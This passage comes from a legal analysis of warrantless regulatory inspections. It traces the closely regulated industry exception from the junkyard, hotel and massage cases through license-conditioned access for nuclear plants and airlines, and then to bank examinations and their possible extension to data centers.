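- The inspection program is certain and regular enough to be "a constitutionally adequate substitute for a warrant". Owners must be able to learn from the statute that the search is lawful and how far it can go, and the statute must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

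The mine law and the junkyard law met these conditions in different ways.

| Condition | Mines | Junkyards |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial interest | Preventing deaths, injuries and disease in one of the country's most hazardous industries | Reducing car theft, after New Yorkers reported more than 130,000 stolen cars in 1976 and losses above $225 million |
| Necessity | Owners can easily hide many hazards if they know an inspector is coming | Stolen cars and parts pass through a yard quickly, so inspectors need to come often and without warning |
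| Substitute for a warrant | Minimum number of visits a year, published standards, no forced entry, and a court hearing if the owner refuses | Visits in business hours only, to vehicle dismantlers and similar businesses only, to examine required records and the vehicles and parts they should list |

The junkyard law was much weaker on the last condition. It set no minimum or maximum number of visits and no criteria for choosing a yard. Police detectives had compiled a list of yards, and the state could not explain why the officers picked Burger's that day. Blackmun replied that a limit on the number of visits was one factor among several, and that the gun law had no such limit either.

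The threshold question, whether the industry was closely regulated, was also easier to satisfy than it had been for mines. New York required a dismantler to register, pay a fee, keep the police book, display a registration number and admit inspectors. The inspection provision was only three years old when the officers arrived. Blackmun answered that cars were fairly new too, and that dismantling them was a modern branch of the junk trade, which New York had regulated for at least 140 years. He also listed similar inspection laws in dozens of other states.

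Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought that if Burger's business counted as closely regulated, nearly every business in New York City would too. No rule governed the condition of Burger's premises, his equipment or his methods. Brennan also objected to counting the inspections themselves as evidence of close regulation, calling it "obvious bootstrapping". Justice Marshall, who had written the mine decision, joined the dissent, so he evidently did not think the junkyard law met that decision's standard.

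Brennan also objected that the police were looking for evidence of crime. Burger had already admitted that he had no police book, so the officers could not have been checking it against his stock. The majority held that a regulatory law may have the same ultimate aim as the criminal law, that police officers may carry out the inspection, and that what they find does not become unusable because it proves a crime. Blackmun added that it would be absurd if a dealer could avoid inspection by keeping no records. This part of the decision also counts against a broad reading of the 2025 Texas immigration ruling.

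The Supreme Court's decision in *New York v. Burger* (1987) settled only what the federal Constitution allows, and states may give businesses stronger protection. New York's highest court did so in *People v. Scott* (1992), rejecting the exception under the state constitution. A state court can therefore strike down a state inspection law even if it meets the *Burger* test.

### Hotels and the question of danger

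The U.S. Supreme Court did not add another industry to the exception in the following decades. In *Patel*, the 2015 Los Angeles hotel case, it refused to add hotels.

Justice Sotomayor first distinguished hotels from the four industries already on the list, writing that nothing inherent in running a hotel "poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Criminals can use hotels, as they can practically any commercial premises, but hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous".

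She then considered the rules for hotels. They needed a license, but so did every business in Los Angeles, and their duties to collect taxes, post their rates and meet sanitary standards did not distinguish them much from other businesses. Sotomayor compared these rules to minimum-wage laws, which the Court in Barlow's case had refused to treat as close regulation. If such general rules were enough, she wrote, citing briefs from Google and the Chamber of Commerce, it would be hard to think of a business that did not count as closely regulated. The city also pointed to centuries of laws on innkeepers. Sotomayor replied that laws requiring inns to take in travelers did not require them to allow searches without a warrant.

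Even if hotels had been closely regulated, the ordinance would have failed two of the three Burger conditions. Warrantless inspections were not necessary, because the police could get an ex parte warrant or guard the register until a hearing. The ordinance also did not limit which hotels officers could search or under what circumstances.

Justice Scalia thought that the majority had invented the requirement of danger. In his view, the exception depended on what owners expected when they entered a business, and courts should consider how long and how thoroughly governments had regulated it and whether other places did the same. All three factors favored applying the exception to hotels. In 1788 Massachusetts still let local officers search inns every Sunday without a warrant, and in 2015 municipalities in at least 41 states had laws like the one in Los Angeles.

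Justice Scalia, dissenting in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, gave little weight to the Court's short list of closely regulated industries. Since 1970 the Court had found only one case in which the businesses were *not* closely regulated, and he argued that both numbers were small mainly because the Court chose to hear few such cases. Lower courts had added pharmacies, massage parlors, commercial fishing, day-care facilities, nursing homes, jewelers, barbershops and rabbit dealers, many of which are no more dangerous than a hotel.

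Scalia's criticism of the necessity ruling is harder to answer. Officials could have obtained ex parte warrants for liquor dealers, gun dealers, mines and junkyards too. If the availability of such a warrant makes a warrantless inspection unnecessary, he argued, the Court had implicitly overruled all four decisions. Sotomayor did not say she was overruling them, and courts have not read her opinion that way. But she did not make clear why a junkyard owner would hide stolen parts before an officer could get a warrant, while a motel owner would not falsify a register in the same time.

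### Lower courts since 2015

After *Patel*, federal appeals courts continued to add industries to the exception or reaffirm ones they had already accepted. *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (9th Cir. 2021) lists several: gambling machines in the First Circuit (2015), commercial trucking in the Seventh (2016), precious-metals dealing in the Sixth (2018) and dump trucks in the Eighth (2019). In 2020 the Fifth Circuit assumed without deciding that pain-management clinics qualified. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, added massage businesses in California.

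Phillip Killgore ran a massage center near Los Angeles under a city permit with 16 conditions on matters such as opening hours, hygiene and advertising. One condition was that he "must allow 2 inspections a year". In 2017 an undercover officer reported an offer of sex, and police searched the business with a warrant. According to Killgore, city officials then entered three times in February 2018 without a warrant or his consent and searched areas closed to the public. The city brought no criminal charges but revoked his permit.

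The Ninth Circuit held that the massage industry was clearly closely regulated. California had licensed it for decades, a 2014 state law set detailed rules for practitioners, and the city had added its own ordinance and the permit. The judges distinguished *Patel* because the Supreme Court had long protected the privacy of hotel rooms. This distinction is weak because the Los Angeles police wanted to read the register at the front desk, and the ordinance gave them no right to enter anyone's room.

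The court also did not ask whether massage poses a clear and significant risk to the public when it classified the industry. It mentioned prostitution and human trafficking only later, as the city's substantial interest. Scalia had relied on the same crimes in his dissent in the hotel case, and the majority had replied that criminals could use almost any premises.

Killgore argued that nothing limited how often officials could inspect. The court answered that the ordinance restricted inspections to business hours and to checking compliance, and that the two annual inspections in his permit were a minimum. An owner reading that permit might well have expected two visits a year. If a court can treat that number as a minimum with no maximum, the condition that is supposed to replace a warrant does little to prevent harassment.

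Other courts have been more careful. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Tenth Circuit revived a challenge to warrantless inspections of Kansas kennels and sent it back to the trial court. *Patel* has at least made it riskier for a government to assume that licensing alone makes a trade closely regulated.

The most recent test of the exception involved monitoring equipment that stays in place. Maine requires lobster fishermen with federal permits to carry GPS trackers on their boats, and Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, sued the state's marine resources commissioner over the requirement. Both sides in *Thompson v. Wilson* accepted that lobster fishing was closely regulated, but they disputed whether the exception allowed tracking around the clock. The First Circuit ruled for the state in 2025.

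Thompson asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in March 2026. By June the Court had asked Maine for a response, according to Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing-industry news service. The Court declined to hear the case on October 5 (ABC News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman who opposes boat tracking*, 2026). About 1,200 Maine fishermen hold the federal permits covered by the rule. The Court's refusal was not a ruling on the case, so the First Circuit's decision binds only the courts below it. But the decision gives agencies in that circuit an argument that the exception can cover continuous electronic monitoring as well as visits.

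The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in its *Thompson v. Wilson* brief that any agency could now copy Maine's method in any closely regulated industry, without a judge's involvement and without an end date. The concession makes the case less useful to agencies than Cato feared, because it leaves open how an industry comes to be closely regulated.

### Whether a legislature can create the exception

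The main objection to the doctrine is that it is circular. The Fourth Amendment limits what the government can do, but under this exception the government can weaken the limit by regulating more. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in his dissent in the mine case that the exception had rested on implied consent, because people who enter a trade that officials have always supervised accept the supervision. But quarries had existed since the beginning of the republic, and Congress had started to regulate them only in 1966, so a quarry owner already in business had not agreed to supervision. Stewart concluded that Congress could now call any industry dangerous, regulate it heavily and send inspectors in without warrants. It could do "industry by industry" what the Court in 1978 had stopped it from doing to all workplaces at once.

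Justice William Rehnquist voted to uphold the mine inspection, but only because the quarry was largely visible from outside. He thought pervasive regulation could not justify it. Governments had pervasively regulated drug crime for longer than Congress had regulated mining, yet nobody thought this allowed Congress to authorize warrantless drug searches. One can reply that those would be criminal searches and that the exception covers only regulatory ones, but the two are harder to distinguish after *Burger*.

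Defenders of the exception usually argue first that the business had notice. A gun dealer, for example, chose the trade, took the license and received the rules every year. This argument is fairly strong for someone who applies for a license after the inspection law is in force, but weak for a business that existed before. Notice also cannot be enough by itself. If it were, Congress could make inspections of every office in the country each Monday reasonable just by announcing them. *Junking Fourth Amendment*, an article on the junkyard case and a related decision, calls reliance on notice and implied consent "wholly inadequate".

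Marshall's argument from nuclear power has more force, since it would be odd if the newest hazards got the weakest inspections. But Stewart had a good answer to the claim that requiring a warrant would be absurd. Without the exception, inspectors could still enter a new and dangerous plant at any time, as long as they had first obtained an ex parte warrant from a judge under a neutral inspection plan.

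Sotomayor gave a better reply in 2015, perhaps without meaning to answer this objection. If an industry must pose a clear and significant risk, the exception depends partly on how dangerous the industry is, and a legislature cannot make an industry dangerous just by regulating it. For 116 years, Los Angeles had required hotels to open their registers, and more than a hundred cities and counties had similar laws, yet the Court refused to apply the exception.

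How much the danger requirement helps depends on whether courts or legislatures decide what is dangerous. In the mine case, Marshall presumed that Congress, by including quarries in the act, had found quarrying dangerous. A court that defers this much returns most of that decision to the legislature. In *Killgore*, the Ninth Circuit classified the industry as closely regulated without discussing danger. The requirement answers the objection only where judges apply it, and they have applied it unevenly since 2015.

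The Burger conditions are a second check, because a closely regulated business can still use them to defeat a badly drafted inspection law. They work best when the statute resembles the mine act, with set inspection intervals, published standards and a hearing after a business refuses entry. The Court has sometimes accepted much less, as it did with the junkyard law.

Stewart was therefore right that a legislature can do a good deal to bring an industry within the exception, but an inspection clause alone is not enough. Brennan's point about bootstrapping has held up to that extent. Los Angeles did not even argue that its register law made hotels closely regulated, and Sotomayor called that restraint wise. Lawmakers would need substantive rules aimed at the particular industry, and after *Patel* they would be unwise to omit evidence of a serious and specific danger. They would also need to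 limit when inspectors come and what they may examine.

A statute that did all this properly would also make warrants easy to get, because its schedule and selection criteria would serve as the neutral inspection plan that a judge needs to see. For an agency that plans a few dozen visits a year, the exception would save some paperwork and a trip to court. It helps an agency like the Auto Crimes Division much more, because that division's officers inspected five to ten businesses a day.

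## Access as a condition of a license in nuclear power and aviation

An employer can turn away a workplace-safety inspector who has no warrant and keep operating. Nuclear plants and airlines are in a weaker position because they need the government's permission to operate, and that permission requires them to admit inspectors. This requirement is a license condition of access, a duty to admit inspectors that a business accepts in return for a license, certificate or contract.

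A statute makes it illegal to operate without a license. The license terms, or the regulations that bind every license holder, require the holder to let inspectors in. If a holder refuses, the agency can impose a fine or suspend or revoke the license. Operating after a suspension or revocation is illegal. Inspectors have little need to force entry, because the company usually has far more to lose by refusing than by letting them in.

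### An office inside the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and many industrial users of radioactive material. Section 161(o) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 authorizes it to provide for whatever inspections of licensed activities the act's purposes require. (International inspectors visit nuclear sites under treaties, on different terms.)

Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, requires anyone who holds or has applied for a reactor license to let the NRC inspect the records, premises, activities and nuclear materials connected with the license. On request, the operator must also provide a rent-free office for the inspectors' exclusive use, with heating, lighting and cleaning. The suggested size for a site with one reactor is 250 square feet, enough for a full-time inspector, a part-time secretary and visiting colleagues. The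 NRC supplies the furniture. The operator's staff must not be able to see or overhear what happens inside.

Companies objected to the cost when the NRC drafted this rule. The NRC refused to adjust its fees to compensate them, answering that an office was "in essence no different" from any other safety requirement that costs money. It did change the floor-area requirement to a guideline.

Resident inspectors, and others whom the NRC names as likely to visit, get the same "immediate unfettered access" as regular employees. They must still identify themselves and follow the plant's security, radiation and safety procedures. The comparison with employees came from the companies' comments on the draft, and it left some questions open. In 1979, an inspector questioned the procedures at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, and the plant's owner wrote to the NRC about them. The NRC's lawyers concluded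 that a plant could insist on escorting non-resident inspectors in vital, radiation and contamination areas, but had to let them walk alone everywhere else.

The rule also requires the operator of a power reactor to ensure that employees and contractors do not tell other people at the plant that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Otherwise, a guard at the gate could phone the control room. Staff expect an inspector to be around, since one works there, but they cannot know which room the inspector will enter next. Having a permanent office at the plant removes most of the difficulty of inspecting at short notice, which comes from having to travel to the site and ask for entry.

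### How much inspection a plant receives

Every operating plant has at least two resident inspectors, and specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect particular subjects. All plants receive a standard "baseline" inspection program, and those with poorer records receive additional inspections. Of the 95 reactors in the program for 2025, 90 were in the highest performance category and received only the baseline, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

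In 2026 the NRC cut the baseline program heavily. Congress had called for more efficient oversight in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, and the president ordered the agency in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) put the existing program at 2,018 hours of direct inspection a year for a typical two-reactor site, about what one person works in a year. The staff proposed 1,245 hours, 38 percent fewer. Emergency preparedness would lose the largest share of its hours, falling from 144 to 63, and reactor safety the smallest, falling from 1,145 to 797.

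The commissioners approved the plan on March 25, 2026, with changes. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) directed that a 175-hour engineering inspection be held every three years instead of annually. The staff had also wanted to abolish a team inspection of how well each plant finds and corrects its own problems, but the commissioners kept it and made it smaller and less frequent. According to NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, the engineering change alone saves about 117 hours a year. After both changes the total should be a little under 1,200 hours, so the cut is slightly larger than the 38 percent the NRC (2026) announced the next day.

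A further vote on April 3 approved a security inspection program that needs about half the previous resources, according to the NRC. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports a drop from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. Inspectors will also do more of their work remotely where documents and interviews are enough, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains.

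The NRC staff justified the cuts by citing the industry's record. Since 2000, the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60 percent, and emergency reactor shutdowns have roughly halved. But inspectors were spending more than 2,000 hours a year at each site during that time, so the record is weak evidence of what will happen when they spend 1,200. The staff conceded that they could not calculate how many inspection hours a plant needs, and that with fewer hours inspectors might miss hidden faults or notice declining performance later. One NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

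The staff's figures are more persuasive about who should do the inspecting. Inspectors had recorded 972 findings under the procedure that covers how plants correct their own problems. Only 12 were above the lowest level of significance, and the teams that visited every two years found none of them. The staff concluded that inspectors were more likely to notice serious problems in their daily work and when following up selected issues. An agency with limited inspection hours may do better to keep a few inspectors at the site than to send a large team occasionally. It would have to keep those positions filled, though, and the NRC reported that seven resident offices fell below 90 percent staffing in 2025.

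The NRC may also rewrite its reactor licensing and oversight rules. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the proposed rewrite, and a July timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists December 29, 2026, as the planned date for the final version.

### Two companies that resisted

On March 30, 1978, NRC investigators began looking into the dismissal of a construction worker at the Callaway plant, which Union Electric was building in Missouri. They wanted to know whether the worker was fired for reporting unsafe conditions, since that might discourage other workers from reporting defects. On April 3, the NRC's *Order to Show Cause Why Construction Permits Should Not Be Suspended* (1978) required the company to justify keeping its permits.

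Union Electric asked for a hearing. The NRC said the hearing would consider whether the company had refused the investigation and whether to suspend the permits until the company allowed it to go ahead. The company controls how long such a suspension lasts. Each day of suspension also costs the company much more than a fine would, because work on a half-built power station has to stop.

This threat was easy to make at Callaway because no one yet depended on the plant's electricity. Closing a working reactor would hurt customers as well as the owner, so an agency might hesitate to do it over a disputed visit. The threat also works poorly against a company that is hiding something worse than its refusal to admit inspectors, because the company may prefer to lose its license for a while and remove the evidence in the meantime.

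The best-known litigation over warrants involved a much smaller business, Radiation Technology of Rockaway, New Jersey, which used radioactive cobalt to treat medical and cosmetic materials. NRC inspectors arrived unannounced at about 7:30 a.m. on October 27, 1976, while the night shift was still at work, and the plant superintendent let them in. The inspectors reported violations that included excessive radiation levels in unrestricted areas, missing warning signs and an unapproved employee working without supervision.

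Martin Welt, the president of Radiation Technology and a former physicist at the Atomic Energy Commission, represented the company himself. He argued that the inspectors had needed a warrant and should not have started without senior management. The NRC's appeal board, a since-abolished internal tribunal, rejected both arguments (*In the Matter of Radiation Technology, Inc.*, 1979). Commercial users of radioactive material had needed federal permission and faced inspections since 1946. The board quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *Barlow's* that a businessman in a regulated industry "in effect consents to the restrictions placed upon him". The company therefore had no expectation of privacy in its use of radioactive material.

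On the second argument, the board noted that the regulations let a company's representatives accompany inspectors but do not require inspectors to wait for them. If inspectors had to wait, the company would decide when inspections happened, and surprise visits would end. The board also thought it reasonable to inspect a plant at any hour it was scheduled to operate, since radiation is as dangerous at night as during office hours. It added in a footnote that demanding records while their custodians were absent would raise a different question.

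The company still did not pay its $4,050 penalty, so the government sued. In *US Nuclear Reg. Com'n v. Radiation Tech., Inc* (1981), in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, the NRC first argued that the superintendent had consented. Welt replied that inspectors "flashing their badges at 7:20 a.m." had in effect threatened force. Judge Meanor could not settle that dispute from the written filings, but he ruled that the inspectors needed neither consent nor a warrant.

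Meanor relied on the Supreme Court's decision about mine inspections, which was seven weeks old. The violations were easy to conceal and quick to disappear, so waiting for a warrant could defeat the inspection. The Atomic Energy Act's inspection scheme was also specific enough to take a warrant's place. This is a better foundation than the appeal board's because Meanor asked whether the inspections were reasonable, while the board had relied on the idea that a company agrees to them by entering the trade.

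His ruling came from a single trial court, concerned a small industrial user, and predates the *Burger* test of 1987. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether NRC inspections need a warrant. A power reactor would satisfy the danger requirement in *Patel* more easily than almost any other business. The inspection scheme's main weakness is that the frequency of visits depends largely on the NRC's manuals and votes, as the cuts of 2026 show, whereas Congress set the number of mine inspections by statute. A court would probably still uphold the scheme because the regulations are so detailed.

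The case took almost five years from the inspection to the judgment, including eight days of hearings, but the inspectors had seen the plant on the first morning. A company whose license requires access usually lets inspectors in first and disputes the consequences later, whereas a law that requires precompliance review allows a company to object before it opens its records.

### Aircraft, airlines and the cockpit

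The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a broader inspection power. Under section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates*, the agency may "reinspect at any time" a civil aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. It may also reinspect certified manufacturers, design organizations and "air agencies", which include repair stations and flying schools, and re-examine pilots.

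A company that carries passengers or freight for the public needs an Air Carrier Certificate or an Operating Certificate, depending on the business. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, some operators of larger airplanes need a certificate even if they do not offer flights to the public. Certificate holders must accept inspections. According to LegalFix's *Conducting tests and inspections*, which reproduces section 119.59 of the aviation regulations, the FAA may inspect or test "at any time or place" to check that the holder is complying with the law, its certificate and its operations specifications, which are the detailed terms on which the FAA lets that company fly.

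An airline must keep its certificate available at its main base, along with a current list of where it keeps each required record and who is responsible for it, so an inspector who arrives unannounced knows whom to ask. For charter and commuter carriers, *14 C.F.R. § 135.73* requires each employee, as well as the company, to allow inspections, including during flight.

FAA inspectors can also ride in the cockpits of the larger airlines' planes. Section 121.548 of the regulations gives free access to any inspector who shows the captain an FAA credential, and a separate rule requires the airline to provide a seat. The captain can still exclude anyone in an emergency if safety requires it. From the cockpit, the inspector can see whether the crew follows its checklists, which the airline's paperwork could not reliably show.

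Under the same section 119.59, the FAA may suspend all or part of an airline's certificate if the airline does not produce the certificate or a required record on request (Code of Federal Regulations, *Conducting tests and inspections*, 2008 edition). The U.S. Code (*49 USC 44709*) also gives the agency a more general power to amend, suspend or revoke a certificate when it decides, after a reinspection or other investigation, that safety and the public interest require this.

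The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA. An appeal normally suspends the order, but if the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The airline may then have to stop flying before anyone outside the FAA has considered its case. If the holder disputes the emergency, the board must rule on that dispute within five days, and it must decide the whole appeal within 60 days. A federal court can review the board's decision but must accept its findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, according to *49 U.S.C. § 44709*.

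The Supreme Court has not decided whether these inspections need a warrant either. The government would have a strong argument that aviation is closely regulated, because the rules cover almost everything an airline does and the danger is obvious. Aircraft also move, so one may leave before an inspector can get a warrant. The wording of the power is more open to challenge, because a rule that allows inspection "at any time or place" limits only the scope of a visit, and *Burger* calls for limits on time and place as well. Courts could read in a requirement of reasonableness, and very likely would for an inspection of an airliner, a hangar or maintenance records. The rule would be much harder to defend if an inspector turned up at midnight at an airline's closed head office.

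The two systems differ mainly in how much the agency has committed itself to in advance.

| | Nuclear reactors | Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the license | The company that builds or operates the reactor | The carrier; manufacturers, repair stations and pilots need their own certificates |
| What leads to a visit | A baseline program at every plant, with more after an event or poor performance | The FAA's decision; section 44709 sets no schedule |
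| Notice | None required, and plant staff may not announce the inspector; large team visits need planning with the company | None required |
| Cost of refusing | Civil penalties, or suspension or loss of the license | Suspension or loss of the certificate, at once in an emergency |
| Appeal | A hearing inside the NRC, then a federal appeals court for license orders; for unpaid penalties the government must sue | The National Transportation Safety Board, then a federal court |

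In the 1970s the largest civil penalty the NRC could impose for one violation was $5,000. Congress raised it to $100,000 in 1980, and inflation adjustments have since increased it. Even the higher fine is small compared with a reactor's revenue, so the NRC's power over the license matters more.

### Whether a license can require a waiver of rights

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government generally may not deny a benefit because someone declines to surrender a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. The power to refuse a license therefore does not by itself allow the government to require that an applicant give up the right to demand a warrant.

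The Supreme Court applied the idea to a business permit in *Frost & Frost Trucking Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1926). California would not let a company haul citrus fruit on public roads under a private contract unless it took on the legal duties of a carrier serving the general public. The Court struck down the requirement, warning that if a state could "compel the surrender of one constitutional right as a condition of its favor", it could compel the surrender of all of them. Without this limit, a legislature could remove most of the Fourth Amendment's protection for businesses by requiring permit applicants to waive it, since almost every business needs some permit.

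Courts have been much more accommodating toward inspections. In *See v. City of Seattle*, the 1967 warehouse case, Justice White wrote that he was not questioning licensing programs that require an inspection before a business opens or sells a product. He said courts should decide challenges to those programs case by case, based on whether the programs were reasonable.

One answer to the objection is that the business did agree to inspection. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), an engineer doing experimental work on aircraft wings for the Navy had accepted a contract clause that opened his accounts to inspection. The Supreme Court held that he had given up any claim to keep the records of that contract private, though it later vacated the judgment for other reasons. This answer is convincing for a contractor who could have looked for other customers, but less so for a reactor owner, who cannot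 lawfully run a reactor without a license from the NRC.

The Court gave a different answer in *Wyman v. James* (1971), in which a mother in New York lost her welfare payments after refusing to let a caseworker visit her home. The Court ruled against her, six to three. The majority thought the visit was not a search, and that it would be reasonable even if it were. It stressed that she had committed no crime by refusing and had lost only the benefit. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the real question was whether the government could use its generosity to "buy up" constitutional rights. A company facing the loss of its license might fairly reply to the majority that its entire business depends on that license.

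Later cases have limited the government's power to rely on consent that it requires. In 2014 the federal appeals court for Florida and neighboring states struck down a Florida law that made welfare applicants take a drug test and sign a consent form. The court found that the state had not shown that testing without suspicion was reasonable, and that requiring applicants to consent did not make it reasonable. The same reasoning applies to a licensed trade. Los Angeles required its hotels to have licenses, but the Supreme Court still struck down the city's law on inspecting their registers in *Patel*.

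Disputes over building permits have produced a stricter test. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if they gave the public a path across their land. The Supreme Court required an "essential nexus" between such a condition and the harm the permit system was meant to prevent, and compared a condition without one to extortion. It also said that permission to build on one's own land was not a government "benefit". *Nollan* concerned the taking of property, which also raises the issue of compensation, and courts have not made its test a general rule for inspections.

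The reactor and airline rules would probably pass that test anyway. A nuclear inspector looks for unsafe handling of the material that the license covers, and an FAA inspector in the cockpit checks the flying that the certificate permits. A rule that made an airline open its employees' homes to inspectors, or give police unrestricted access to its customer records, would have a much weaker connection to safe flight.

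A license condition of access adds little to the government's constitutional power to inspect. The government hardly needs the company's agreement to a reasonable inspection, and a forced agreement should not make an unreasonable one constitutional. The license is still very useful in practice, because the company knows in advance what inspectors may see and the agency has a penalty strong enough that most companies will let inspectors in.

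Data centers have no equivalent federal operating license, so Congress would have to create one before it could make access a condition of holding it. The owners of existing data centers would then have to accept inspectors or close buildings that had already cost them billions of dollars. They could argue with some force that this was no real choice. A government lawyer would therefore do better to defend the inspections as reasonable than to claim that the owners had agreed to them.

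## Examination by financial regulators and its extension to data centers

Data centers have no federal operating license, but some of their largest customers are federally licensed banks. Banks keep accounts and process payments on computers rented from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Bank regulators have some of the broadest inspection powers in American law, and over the past decade, financial regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have begun to apply such powers to the companies that hold the banks' data.

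### Standing access to banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters national banks and sends examiners into them. Section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code (*Bank Examinations*, 2010) lets an examiner make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The Comptroller decides how often to examine each bank. Examiners do not need to suspect wrongdoing, and the section does not limit which rooms or papers they may see.

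Section 1820 gives similar powers to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It also requires a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. In September 2026 the agencies raised the size limit for the 18-month cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets after a change in the law, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* reports that nearly 200 more banks may qualify.

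The OCC and the Federal Reserve examine the largest banks year-round. They have long kept teams of examiners on site, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who read internal reports as managers produce them and can ask about them in person. A known weakness of this arrangement is that examiners may grow too close to the people they examine. The OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington later took a job there, and in 2004 Congress made senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they had overseen.

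Examiners normally tell a bank well in advance that they are coming and list the documents they want. They then test samples of loans, check internal controls and interview staff. The results go into a report and a rating, which the bank must keep secret along with most of its correspondence with the examiners. Regulators fear that publishing a poor rating could start a run on the bank, and they think bankers are franker in private. In August 2026 the OCC proposed a formal definition of this "confidential supervisory information" (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC proposes new requirements for releasing confidential information*, 2026).

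A bank can hardly refuse an examination, because it needs its charter and deposit insurance. Corruptly obstructing an examination is also a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. The Fourth Amendment has not limited examiners much either. In *United States v. Chuang* (1990), the federal appeals court in New York treated banking as a closely regulated industry and upheld the OCC's warrantless examination of papers in the office of a national bank's chief executive.

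The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a narrower power over securities firms. Section 17(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 makes brokers' records subject to reasonable SEC examinations "at any time, or from time to time". Section 204 of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 uses nearly the same words for investment advisers. Neither section requires yearly examinations, and the SEC selects many firms based on risk. It can arrive unannounced, although it usually requests documents first.

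Both sections open *records* to examination, whereas section 481 covers all of a bank's affairs. A data center law copied from the securities laws would let an official demand the hardware inventory at any time, but would not clearly let the official open a rack and check the inventory against what is inside.

### Supervision and law enforcement

In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, wrote to several national banks asking for private data on their mortgage lending to find out whether they had broken the state's fair-lending laws. He made clear he would subpoena them if they did not cooperate. The OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop him, relying on section 484 of title 12, which reserves "visitorial powers" over national banks largely to federal officials. The phrase comes from old English law, under which the sovereign could "visit" a corporation to supervise how it was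 run.

In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New York could sue national banks for breaking its laws, but that its attorney general could not demand their records on his own authority. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, distinguished supervising a corporation from enforcing the law against it. A supervisor can inspect the books whenever it likes without giving a reason, while a law enforcer has to file a lawsuit, survive a motion to dismiss and request documents in a process overseen by a judge, who will stop "fishing expeditions".

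*Cuomo* interpreted a banking statute and did not apply the Fourth Amendment, so it creates no right of entry. It explains why companies resist coming under a supervisor even when they have no wrongdoing to conceal. It also shows that Congress can reserve routine inspection to federal officials while leaving states free to sue. Congress could do the same for data centers if several states wanted to send in their own inspectors.

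### From banks to their suppliers

Banks began hiring outside computer firms in the 1960s, and Congress did not want that work to escape examination. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a regularly examined bank has someone else perform certain services, its regulator can examine the performance "as if such services were being performed by the depository institution itself" (U.S. Code, 2010), wherever the work is done. The bank must tell its regulator about the contract within 30 days.

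In theory this is a strong power, since a bank could hardly keep examiners out of its own computer room, but it covers only the services supplied to banks, not the supplier's other work. The act's list of services dates from the era of paper checks. It includes sorting checks, computing interest and "similar functions" to bookkeeping and accounting, and the agencies have to fit cloud computing into those words.

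Enforcement is even less certain. Under the act, a "bank service company", meaning a company that banks own, is subject to the same enforcement provisions as a bank. The sentence on independent suppliers makes their work subject to "regulation and examination" but contains no penalty of its own. If a cloud provider refused, the regulator's most reliable remedy would probably be to press the banks to switch providers. The constitutional position is also unsettled, because even if banking is closely regulated, a cloud company that sells to banks, retailers and universities could argue that it never entered the banking business.

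The agencies use this power. They jointly select "significant service providers" for special attention, based on factors such as the number of banks a provider serves and the volume of payments it handles, according to Banking Dive. The FDIC's inspector general reviewed the agency's part in the program in an August 2025 memo (FDIC OIG, 2025) but could not tell whether the program was working, because the FDIC had set no measurable goals tied to its success.

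### The 2019 visit to Amazon

In April 2019, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. Nearly everything outsiders know about the visit comes from a Wall Street Journal article published that August, which other outlets summarized. Singh (2019) reported for Reuters that the examiners focused on Amazon's resilience and backup systems. Amazon let them read some documents on its laptops but did not let them take anything away. An employee chaperoned them, according to The Daily Beast's *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia*.

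The Federal Reserve later asked for more documents. Banking Dive reported that Amazon pushed back and wanted to know how the regulator would store and use its data, who would see it, and for how long.

This may not have been an inspection of a data center, though people often describe it as one. Most accounts mention a "facility", while *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, places the visit at Amazon's offices and calls it the first formal examination of a cloud provider. None of these accounts establishes that the examiners walked through a server hall. Arthur Lindo, a senior Federal Reserve supervisor, told Risk.net that more such examinations were coming and that the Fed was hiring people to do them.

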